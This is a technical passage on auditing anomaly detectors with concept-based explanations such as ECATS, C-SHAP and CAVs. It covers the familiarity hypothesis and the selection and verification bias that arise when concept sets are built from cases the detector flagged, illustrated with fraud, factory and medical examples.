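*ECATS* (Ferfoglia, Saveri and colleagues, 2024) describes an anomaly detector that uses signal temporal logic. A formula in this language can specify that a condition holds throughout a time interval, at some point in it, or until another condition holds. Such formulas can easily express order and absence, which are awkward to show with examples. One formula requires the signal to exceed 28.7 at some point in the first 24 time units. Each formula also has a robustness, a number that measures how clearly the signal meets it. If the signal peaks at 30 in that interval, the robustness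 is 1.3.

The network compares a signal with a fixed set of formulas, weights the formulas, and classifies the signal as normal or anomalous. Its accuracy averaged 96.5% on 200 recordings from a train's cruise control, half of them anomalous. The test is small, and it is easy because a clear-cut condition separates the two classes, apart from seven outliers.

The explanations also need careful reading. The formula with 28.7 originally had a threshold of 37.3, which no recording exceeded. Ferfoglia and colleagues shifted the threshold afterwards so that people could see the difference between the classes, so the formula in the explanation is not quite the one the network used. ECATS is also a new detector and cannot explain an existing one. An auditor could still define a concept set by collecting every recording that satisfies a given ECATS formula.

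ECLAD-ts joins an existing network's activations from several layers at each time step into one vector and groups the vectors into clusters. Each cluster is a candidate concept, which a person names after looking at the stretches of signal that belong to it. Holzapfel and colleagues tested it on classifiers trained on artificial signals. In one test, a short pattern interrupted the background in one class but never in the other. A network that classified every signal correctly relied mainly on uninterrupted background. It also encoded the short pattern, but ECLAD-ts rated it less important. An auditor who had tested only the short pattern would have missed that the network relied mainly on the pattern's absence.

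Because ECLAD-ts clusters the network's activations, it can find patterns that nobody thought to test for, but only if the network encodes them. The number of clusters is also a matter of judgement. Holzapfel and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 and chose by eye which versions to display.

C-SHAP doesn't need access to the network's layers. It splits a signal into components, such as a trend, faster fluctuations and changes in amplitude, then replaces components with an uninformative value and records the model's output. The components must add up to the original signal, so that the model receives that signal when no component is replaced. Each component's contribution is its Shapley value, calculated from the model's output. Choi and colleagues used the same kind of average to rank concepts, but calculated it from completeness.

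Jutte and colleagues applied C-SHAP to networks that recognise human movements and predict how long a machine will last. Of the three methods, it seems the best suited to an existing detector because it needs only the detector's score. However, removing a signal's trend may itself create an anomaly. If a machine normally warms up every morning, a flat temperature curve could raise the score, and the trend would seem to make the signal look normal. It is therefore better to replace the trend with one from an ordinary day than with a flat line.

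### Catching a pattern without encoding it

A detector can flag a fault without encoding it. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) studied classifiers that should notice objects from categories missing from their training data. A simple and effective method is to treat a low maximum logit as a sign of novelty. They hypothesize that this works mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network detects new ones. If so, a classifier of cats and dogs would flag a lorry because fur, ears and paws are absent, even if it has no representation of wheels.

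In the factory, a network might have a feature for brushed metal with an activation of 4 on every clean part. If a stain covers the brushing, the activation drops to 0. The nearest stored vector in PatchCore's memory bank still has a 4 for that feature, so the distance between it and the stained part's vector is at least 4, even though the network has no feature for stains.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six categories of small photographs and tested it on those and four new ones. Images from the known categories produced about 10 activations above 1 on average, compared with 6 for images from the new categories.

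They then looked for the features behind the low logits. They trained a classifier on eight categories of object and blurred only the object in each test image, so any feature whose activation changed had to depend on the object. In the image with the lowest maximum logit among the new categories, features that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class accounted for a drop of 6.23 in the logit. Features that are normally inactive when the object is present, and count against the class when active, accounted for 1.11. Features that respond to an object and count against the class, through which new features could have lowered the logit, contributed only 0.13. Across all 857 images from new categories, the absence of familiar features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

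Three predictions also held up. The first was that the largest logit would detect anomalies better than the Mahalanobis distance, which does not single out the features relevant to each class. On five data sets, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 for the Mahalanobis distance. The second was that hiding a known object would make it look new, and blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The third was that training on 80 extra categories would help by adding more specific features, and it raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

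The analysis of individual features is the strongest evidence here. The gain from extra categories could have other causes, since more varied training data tends to improve a network in many ways. All the experiments used classifiers, so the hypothesis remains untested for autoencoders and one-class networks. It could apply to a one-class network with a centre of (3, 3), where a part that activates neither feature would score 18, whereas the same part would score almost nothing if the centre were near (0, 0).

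A concept probe can fail even when the detector flags every example of the concept. Suppose the detector registers stains and dents only as missing brushed texture. Both defects then produce the same activations, so a probe trained to separate stained parts from dented ones will fail. A probe trained to separate stained parts from clean ones will still succeed, because it detects the missing texture. A more useful concept to test in this case is "intact brushed metal", which should lower the anomaly score.

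The hypothesis also predicts which faults a detector will miss. Dietterich and Guyer note that a detector can miss a new object when a familiar one appears beside it, because the familiar object keeps the logit high. They suggest scoring each object separately, and PatchCore does something similar with patches. A detector can also miss novel categories that closely resemble known ones, because the classifier confidently mistakes them for known ones. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

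Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to detect features that a network does not represent. They used a type of network that reduces to a single linear step for any one input, which shows the part of the input that the network responded to. Their novelty score is one minus the cosine similarity between this part and the whole input, and they add it to an ordinary distance from normal examples. They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks, but the average gain was small. The best earlier method averages 0.939 AUROC, and their eight values average 0.946, although they print 0.953. On MVTec AD the combined score reached 0.893, well below the 0.991 they list for PatchCore, so a factory that already uses PatchCore has little reason to switch.

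### Finding out why a probe failed

An auditor whose scratch probe fails can narrow down the cause with five checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Probe for a concept that the detector certainly encodes, with the same layer and the same number of examples. For an autoencoder, anything that varies between parts and reappears correctly in the rebuilt copy will do, such as the angle of the part. If this probe fails too, the fault probably lies in the software, the layer or the number of examples.
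2. Run the scratch examples through an untrained copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does better there than on the detector, the examples are usable and training has removed the information or made it harder to read. If it fails on both, try a large general-purpose image network. Success there also clears the examples, while failure on all three points to bad labels or very faint scratches, and a second inspector should sort the photographs again.
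3. Probe the other layers. A scratch that is readable early and unreadable later may have been lost on the way to the score, or it may have changed into a form that a linear probe cannot read.
4. Try a non-linear probe, such as the kernel probe behind concept activation regions, on both the detector and its untrained copy. If accuracy rises from 55% to 85% on the detector but only to 60% on the copy, the linear probe was too simple. If it rises to 85% on both, the probe may have learned to recognise scratches by itself.
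5. Insert the pattern into normal inputs and recompute the anomaly score. For a scratch this means drawing one, with a patch of clean metal as a control for the editing. For a missing screw it means painting the screw out, for a drift adding a tenth of a degree an hour to a normal recording, and for card testing adding small payments to a customer's history.

The last check needs no probe, and its result can differ from those of the other four:

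| Probes on the detector | Score after inserting scratches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the non-linear probe works | Rises | The detector uses scratches, but they have no single direction |
| One or more work | Stays the same | The detector encodes scratches without using them |
| All fail, though the examples work elsewhere | Rises | The detector responds to what the scratch hides or disturbs |
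| All fail, though the examples work elsewhere | Stays the same | The detector probably does not encode scratches and will miss them |

The last row requires scratches of several sizes, because a score that doesn't change for a faint scratch may still change for a deep one. With PatchCore, the auditor should also draw the scratch on parts that have no other unusual patch, because such a patch could determine the score by itself.

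## Concepts taken from cases the detector has already flagged

A working probe can mislead an auditor who built its concept set from cases the detector had already flagged. Auditors often use those cases because they have labels. A bank's analysts investigate the payments that raise an alarm and record what they find, but nobody investigates the rest unless a customer complains. In a factory, inspectors re-examine the parts the detector rejects, and the rest go to the customer. An auditor who asks for fifty confirmed examples of a fault will therefore probably get only ones the detector caught.

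Such a set can make it look as if the detector has learned a whole concept when it has learned only part of it.

### Two variants of one fraud

Suppose criminals take over bank customers' accounts in two ways. In variant A they log in from a new device and send a large sum abroad. In variant B they change the delivery address and order ordinary goods for ordinary amounts. The analysts call both "account takeover". Among 10,000 payments there are 80 cases of A and 20 of B, and the detector catches 90% of A and 10% of B:

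| Variant | Cases | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 100 | 74 | 26 |

Variant A makes up 80% of the fraud but 97% of the flagged fraud. Suppose A raises the first activation in the probed layer by 4 and B raises the second by 3. The average flagged case then differs from a normal payment by (3.9, 0.1), so the CAV for "account takeover" is practically the direction of A alone. With all 100 cases, the difference would be (3.2, 0.6), which still points mostly towards A. Even after collecting every case, the auditor would therefore need a separate CAV for each variant.

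The usual accuracy check does not reveal the problem. If the probe recognises 95% of A cases and 5% of B cases, it recognises 93% of held-out flagged cases but only 33% of the fraud the detector missed. The auditor could report that the detector encodes and uses "account takeover", even though the detector misses 18 of the 20 B cases. The auditor also cannot work out the catch rate from this concept set, because the detector caught every case in it.

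Using only flagged cases can distort the concept set even if a fault has only one form. Suppose a clean metal part scores 3, a scratch adds 4, glare adds 4, and the threshold for flagging is 10. Glare affects 20% of parts, scratched or not. A scratched part scores 7 without glare and 11 with it, so every flagged scratched part has glare, compared with 20% of the clean parts in the contrast set. If a scratch shifts the activations by (1, 0) and glare shifts them by (0, 1), the difference between the two sets' mean activations is (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees from the scratch direction. Choosing only clean parts with glare for the contrast set would correct this, but the auditor has to notice the glare first.

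### A positive result by algebra

With a one-class network, which scores an input by its squared distance from a centre c, a concept set of flagged cases makes a positive result almost inevitable. Let f be the average activation vector of the flagged cases. If the normal examples average c, the difference-of-means CAV is

v = (f − c) / ‖f − c‖

The mean derivative of the anomaly score over the same flagged cases is

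2(f − c)·v = 2‖f − c‖

This is twice a distance, so it is positive unless the flagged cases average exactly c. The calculation does not depend on what the cases show.

The five flagged inputs in the earlier worked example average (0.9, 1.9), and their centre is (0, 0), so the mean derivative along their own CAV is about 4.2. This value would be the same whatever the auditor named the set. Four of the five derivatives are positive, which gives a TCAV score of 0.8. The algebra guarantees only that the mean is positive, so the TCAV score could be lower in other cases.

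The mean derivative stays positive even if the normal examples do not average exactly c, as long as their average lies closer to c than f does. A similar result holds for any detector whose score is roughly linear in the layer's activations. The derivative along the difference of means, before rescaling, is then the gap in average anomaly score between the concept set and the contrast set. That gap must be positive if the detector flagged everything in the concept set and nothing in the contrast set.

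Random directions are useless as a control here. Because v points exactly from c to f, no other unit vector gives a larger mean derivative over these cases. The flagged cases' CAV therefore gives a mean derivative at least as large as any random CAV does, whatever the cases have in common. In a layer with 1,000 activations, a uniformly random direction typically gives a mean derivative about 1/32 as large in magnitude.

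Computing the CAV from half of the flagged cases and the derivatives from the other half removes part of the problem. Suppose 50 flagged cases each lie 5 units from the centre in unrelated directions. By chance, their average lies about 0.7 units from the centre, so the full set gives a mean derivative of about 1.4. With separate halves, the mean derivative is zero on average, as it should be. But if a moved lamp has shifted all the flagged cases the same way, both halves share that shift and the mean derivative is positive again.

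A better control is to repeat the whole procedure with flagged cases of other kinds. They passed the same threshold, so their results also include the effect of having been flagged. Take three flagged groups of equal size and a centre at (0, 0):

| Flagged group | Average activations | Mean derivative along its own CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Scratched | (4, 1) | 8.2 |
| Dented | (4, −1) | 8.2 |
| Stained | (3, 2) | 7.2 |

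The value of 8.2 for scratches looks high compared with random directions but ordinary compared with dents. The groups need to be the same size because the average of a small group tends to lie farther from the centre by chance.

The auditor can also use the dented parts as the contrast set. If the scratched parts' average lies at distance S from the centre, the dented parts' average at distance D, and the two averages are L apart, the mean derivative over the scratched parts is

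(S² − D² + L²) / L

This can be negative, as it is for scratched parts at (1, 1) and dented parts at (4, 0), where it is about −1.3. But it equals L, which is positive, when the two groups are equally far from the centre. The auditor should therefore compare it with the same calculation for other pairs of faults, such as stains against dents.

### Concepts learned from a model's own decisions

Choi and colleagues use a separability term to favour concepts that distinguish images the detector flagged from images it passed. They pool the classifier's training images with outside images, then group them by the detector's decision rather than by source.

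This grouping makes sense for explaining the detector's decisions. If the detector wrongly passes an outside image, it belongs with the other passed images, since the aim is to find what they have in common. But the grouping also hides missed anomalies. In the fraud example, B makes up 2.7% of the flagged fraud and 0.2% of the 9,926 unflagged payments, a gap of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 97 points for A. Separability depends on the square of the gap, so a concept for A would count about 1,500 times as much as one for B, before allowing for the spread within each group.

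An auditor with a set of known anomalies could compute separability twice, once with the detector's groups and once with the true groups. A concept that separates the true groups well but the detector's groups poorly would point to a kind of anomaly the detector misses.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use CAVs to find more examples of a concept. They look for marks that should not affect a diagnosis, such as rulers in photographs of skin. Their method is a loop:

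1. Cluster the model's explanations or internal features, and have people inspect the outliers. This gives a small initial set of images with the mark.
2. Train a CAV on that set.
3. Rank the other images by the dot product of their activations with the CAV.
4. Have a person inspect the top images and correct their labels.
5. Train the CAV again with the corrected labels, and repeat.

Among images with no label for a ruler, those with the highest scores did contain one, and the same was true of pacemakers in chest X-rays. The researchers also added marks such as timestamps to some images, so that they knew which images contained them. CAVs generally separated marked from unmarked images better than the best single neuron did, but the results depended on the layer. CAVs for pacemakers worked in late layers and failed in earlier ones.

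These tests show that the loop can find overlooked cases of the kind it started with, but they do not test whether it can find a second variant that the model represents differently. Suppose the auditor of the fraud detector starts with the 74 flagged cases and inspects the 100 unflagged payments that rank highest along their CAV. If normal payments have a spread of 1 in each activation, and the missed A cases resemble the caught ones, the auditor would find 7 or 8 of the 8 missed A cases and, on average, 0.2 of the 18 missed B cases. The concept set would grow to about 80 A and 2 B cases, raising A's share from 97% to 98%. Repeating the loop makes the auditor more confident in the concept set, even though it still omits nearly all B cases.

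Pahde and colleagues list poorly chosen examples among the method's limitations. They also found that marks with a dominant influence on the model, such as the inserted timestamp, may not show up clearly as outliers. The initial set can therefore miss an entire concept as well as a variant of one.

### Training on one kind of anomaly

Selection does further damage if the bank also trains its detector on the confirmed alarms. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data, such as Deep SVDD, with versions also trained on labelled anomalies from a single class, such as Deep SAD. They measured recall, the share of anomalies caught, with the threshold set for a fixed rate of false alarms.

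On recordings of mobile-phone frequency misuse, training on one kind of misuse raised recall for that kind and a closely related one from almost zero to more than 93%. Recall for two dissimilar kinds fell by more than 50%. On photographs of clothes, with tops treated as normal, training on shirts improved detection of similar items such as pullovers. Recall for dissimilar items such as boots stayed about the same or fell substantially.

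The harm depended on how closely the labelled anomalies resembled normal data. When the labelled class was sneakers, which look nothing like tops, recall rose to at least 0.8 for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and hardly changed for the other classes. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on anomalies that resemble normal data changes the scoring function more, which affects other anomalies unevenly. Training on both shirts and sneakers helped overall but lowered recall for trousers under all three weightings they tried.

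They saw similar trends in all six detectors and three datasets, so the effect does not seem peculiar to one design. But they chose the labelled classes themselves rather than taking them from a detector's alarms. Flagged cases are usually those the detector scores as least like normal data, which may make the milder outcome more likely. Fraud that imitates ordinary customers would be more like the shirt example.

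If retraining raised the catch rate for A from 90% to 95% and lowered it for B from 10% to 5%, the next concept set would contain 76 A cases and one B case. The average result for "account takeover" would look better, since the detector would catch 77 cases instead of 74. A bank that keeps a fixed test set with both variants would notice the drop for B.

### Selective labels

Similar problems arise when a decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court can't learn whether that defendant would have failed to return, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

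In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a lender that wanted to test an automated system on past loan applications. Repayment records showed whether the system would have been right to refuse loans that loan officers had approved, but there were no records for loans that officers had refused and the system would have approved. D'Amour discusses recent work showing that such data can only bound an automated system's performance. With one set of past decisions, the width of the bounds is proportional to the share of applications that people refused and the system would approve.

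The same gap appears when a bank compares a new fraud detector with the old one. Payments that only the new detector flags have no label, and they could include the missed B cases or many false alarms. Without further assumptions, the bounds on recall can be almost useless. For example, with 74 confirmed cases and 9,926 unreviewed payments, the old detector's recall could be anywhere from 0.7% to 100%.

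An auditor knows a detector's inputs and threshold exactly, whereas a judge may act on impressions that nobody records. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections for selection often fail even without such hidden information. One such correction gives more weight to the kinds of case that rarely get a label, by weighting each case by one divided by its chance of review. With a strict threshold, an unflagged payment has no chance of review, so its weight is undefined.

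That paper proposes filling in missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision, if their consistency reflects expertise. This could help where people judge every case, but not at the bank, whose analysts never saw the unflagged payments. The auditor can't rely on the detector's consistency in passing B cases instead, because the audit has to question those decisions.

### Verification bias in medical tests

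Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually biopsy patients with an abnormal scan and rarely biopsy the others, so researchers have few chances to discover a disease that the scan missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive cases makes a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look too high and its specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears) look too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

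Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only the patients with a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%.

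Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983 that scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of the 75 biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, the expected number among all 100 such patients is 67. If 5 of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, the expected number among all 400 is 50. The corrected sensitivity is

67 / (67 + 50) = 57%

The correction also raises specificity from 58% to 91%. The scan is very specific and not very sensitive, the reverse of what the naive analysis indicates.

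The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a handful of patients. Cronin and Vickers changed only the number of cancers among the 40 biopsies after a normal scan:

| Missed cancers found | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

They also simulated screening 5,000 people with a test whose true AUROC was 0.75. When everyone had the definitive examination, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.73 and 0.77. When only 10% had it, mostly people with high test results, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. They compare this precision with that of a study 98% smaller. In one published study of a test for human papillomavirus, the corrected sensitivity was 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases, but one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

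Much of this also applies to detectors. An alarm corresponds to an abnormal scan, and the analyst's investigation to the biopsy. The precision of the alarms, meaning the share that prove to be fraud, remains trustworthy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that a test's predictive values are unbiased if its result alone determines who gets the definitive examination. This condition does not keep estimates of recall unbiased.

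The correction suits the bank less well because it assumes that only the test result influenced who had a biopsy. The bank's analysts investigate few unflagged payments, and those come from customers complaining about fraud they noticed. Scaling up from these complaints would therefore exaggerate fraud among the unflagged payments as a whole, while still missing any variant that victims do not notice.

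Banks may also label payments as normal because nobody complained. Medical researchers use the term differential verification when positive and negative results are confirmed by different methods. Missed fraud then enters the contrast set, but 26 fraudulent payments among 9,926 barely change its average. The mislabelling matters more in testing, where correctly recognising a missed B case counts as an error.

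### Finding cases that the detector did not select

The simplest remedy is to get cases from a source independent of the detector. Wagner and colleagues did this in their ECG audit by applying written diagnostic rules to recordings, regardless of the network's output. A bank could use complaints, police reports, cases from another bank, or the alarms of a second detector that works differently. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial of two live decision systems can narrow the bounds on a third, because each system reveals outcomes that the other does not. The bank could likewise assign payments at random to two detectors and have analysts review both sets of alarms.

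Each source has limitations. Complaints may arrive weeks later, and a second detector may miss the same variant as the first. Cases from another bank may differ in currency, customers and record format, so the probe could learn to recognise the bank rather than the concept. To prevent this, the auditor needs normal payments from the same bank for the contrast set, but that bank may not be willing to share them.

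Inserting the pattern into normal cases avoids selection, because the auditor decides how many cases of each variant to make. For example, the auditor could copy 200 normal payments, edit half to follow variant A and half to follow variant B, and run the detector on all of them. If the edited payments behave like real fraud, the detector should flag about 90 of the A cases and 10 of the B cases. The standard error of the flag rate for B would be only 3 percentage points. The auditor can also put all 200 payments, including those the detector passes, into separate concept sets for A and B.

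This takes few resources, but the auditor must already know about variant B and be able to imitate it well. It also doesn't show how common B is.

Only a random review of unflagged cases can reveal a variant that nobody has thought of and estimate how common it is. It is expensive. A 10% sample of the 9,926 unflagged payments means 993 investigations, 13 times as many as the 74 confirmed cases. On average it would find 0.8 missed A cases and 1.8 missed B cases. Each one counts as ten, because it had a one-in-ten chance of review, while the two flagged B cases count as one each. The estimate for B varies widely:

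| Missed B cases in the sample | Chance | Estimated number of B cases | Estimated share of B caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 12 | 17% |
| 2 | 28% | 22 | 9% |
| 3 | 17% | 32 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 10% | 42 or more | 5% or less |

The estimated number of B cases averages 20, the true number, but in about one review in seven the detector would appear to catch every B case. An auditor who finds no missed cases should therefore report how many there could still be, given the sample size. With a 10% sample, the chance of finding none falls below 5% only if there are at least about 29 missed cases.

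The sample size needed also grows as anomalies become rarer. Ye and colleagues derived a number of labelled cases sufficient to estimate the difference in recall between two detectors to within ε. If anomalies make up a share α of the cases, this number grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²), so halving the share of anomalies quadruples it. The guarantee covers the worst case, and fewer labels may be enough in practice.

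The auditor can apply the same weights when computing the CAV. Suppose the sample contains one missed A case and two missed B cases. The weighted total is 82 for A and 22 for B, so B makes up 21% of the concept set, close to its true share of 20%. But the two missed B cases supply 20 of B's 22 points, so for estimating an average, the four B cases are only about as informative as 2.4 equally weighted ones. Weighting corrects the mix of variants on average, but the auditor still has little information about what B looks like.

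Reviewing more payments near the threshold can help if the missed cases are there. With the same 993 investigations, analysts could review half of the highest-scoring 10% of unflagged payments and about 5.6% of the rest. If all the missed B cases were in that top 10%, the review would find nine of them on average instead of 1.8. If they were all among the rest, it would find one on average, with a weight of 18. Since the detector gives B cases low scores, this approach might find fewer of them.

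A small random sample is more useful as a starting point for the retrieval loop. If it contains two missed B cases, the auditor can recognise the two flagged B cases as the same variant and train a separate CAV on all four. In a layer with 100 activations, each with a spread of 1, this CAV would be noisy. Even so, the 100 unreviewed payments that rank highest along it would contain three or four of the 16 remaining B cases on average, compared with about 0.2 in another 100 payments drawn at random.
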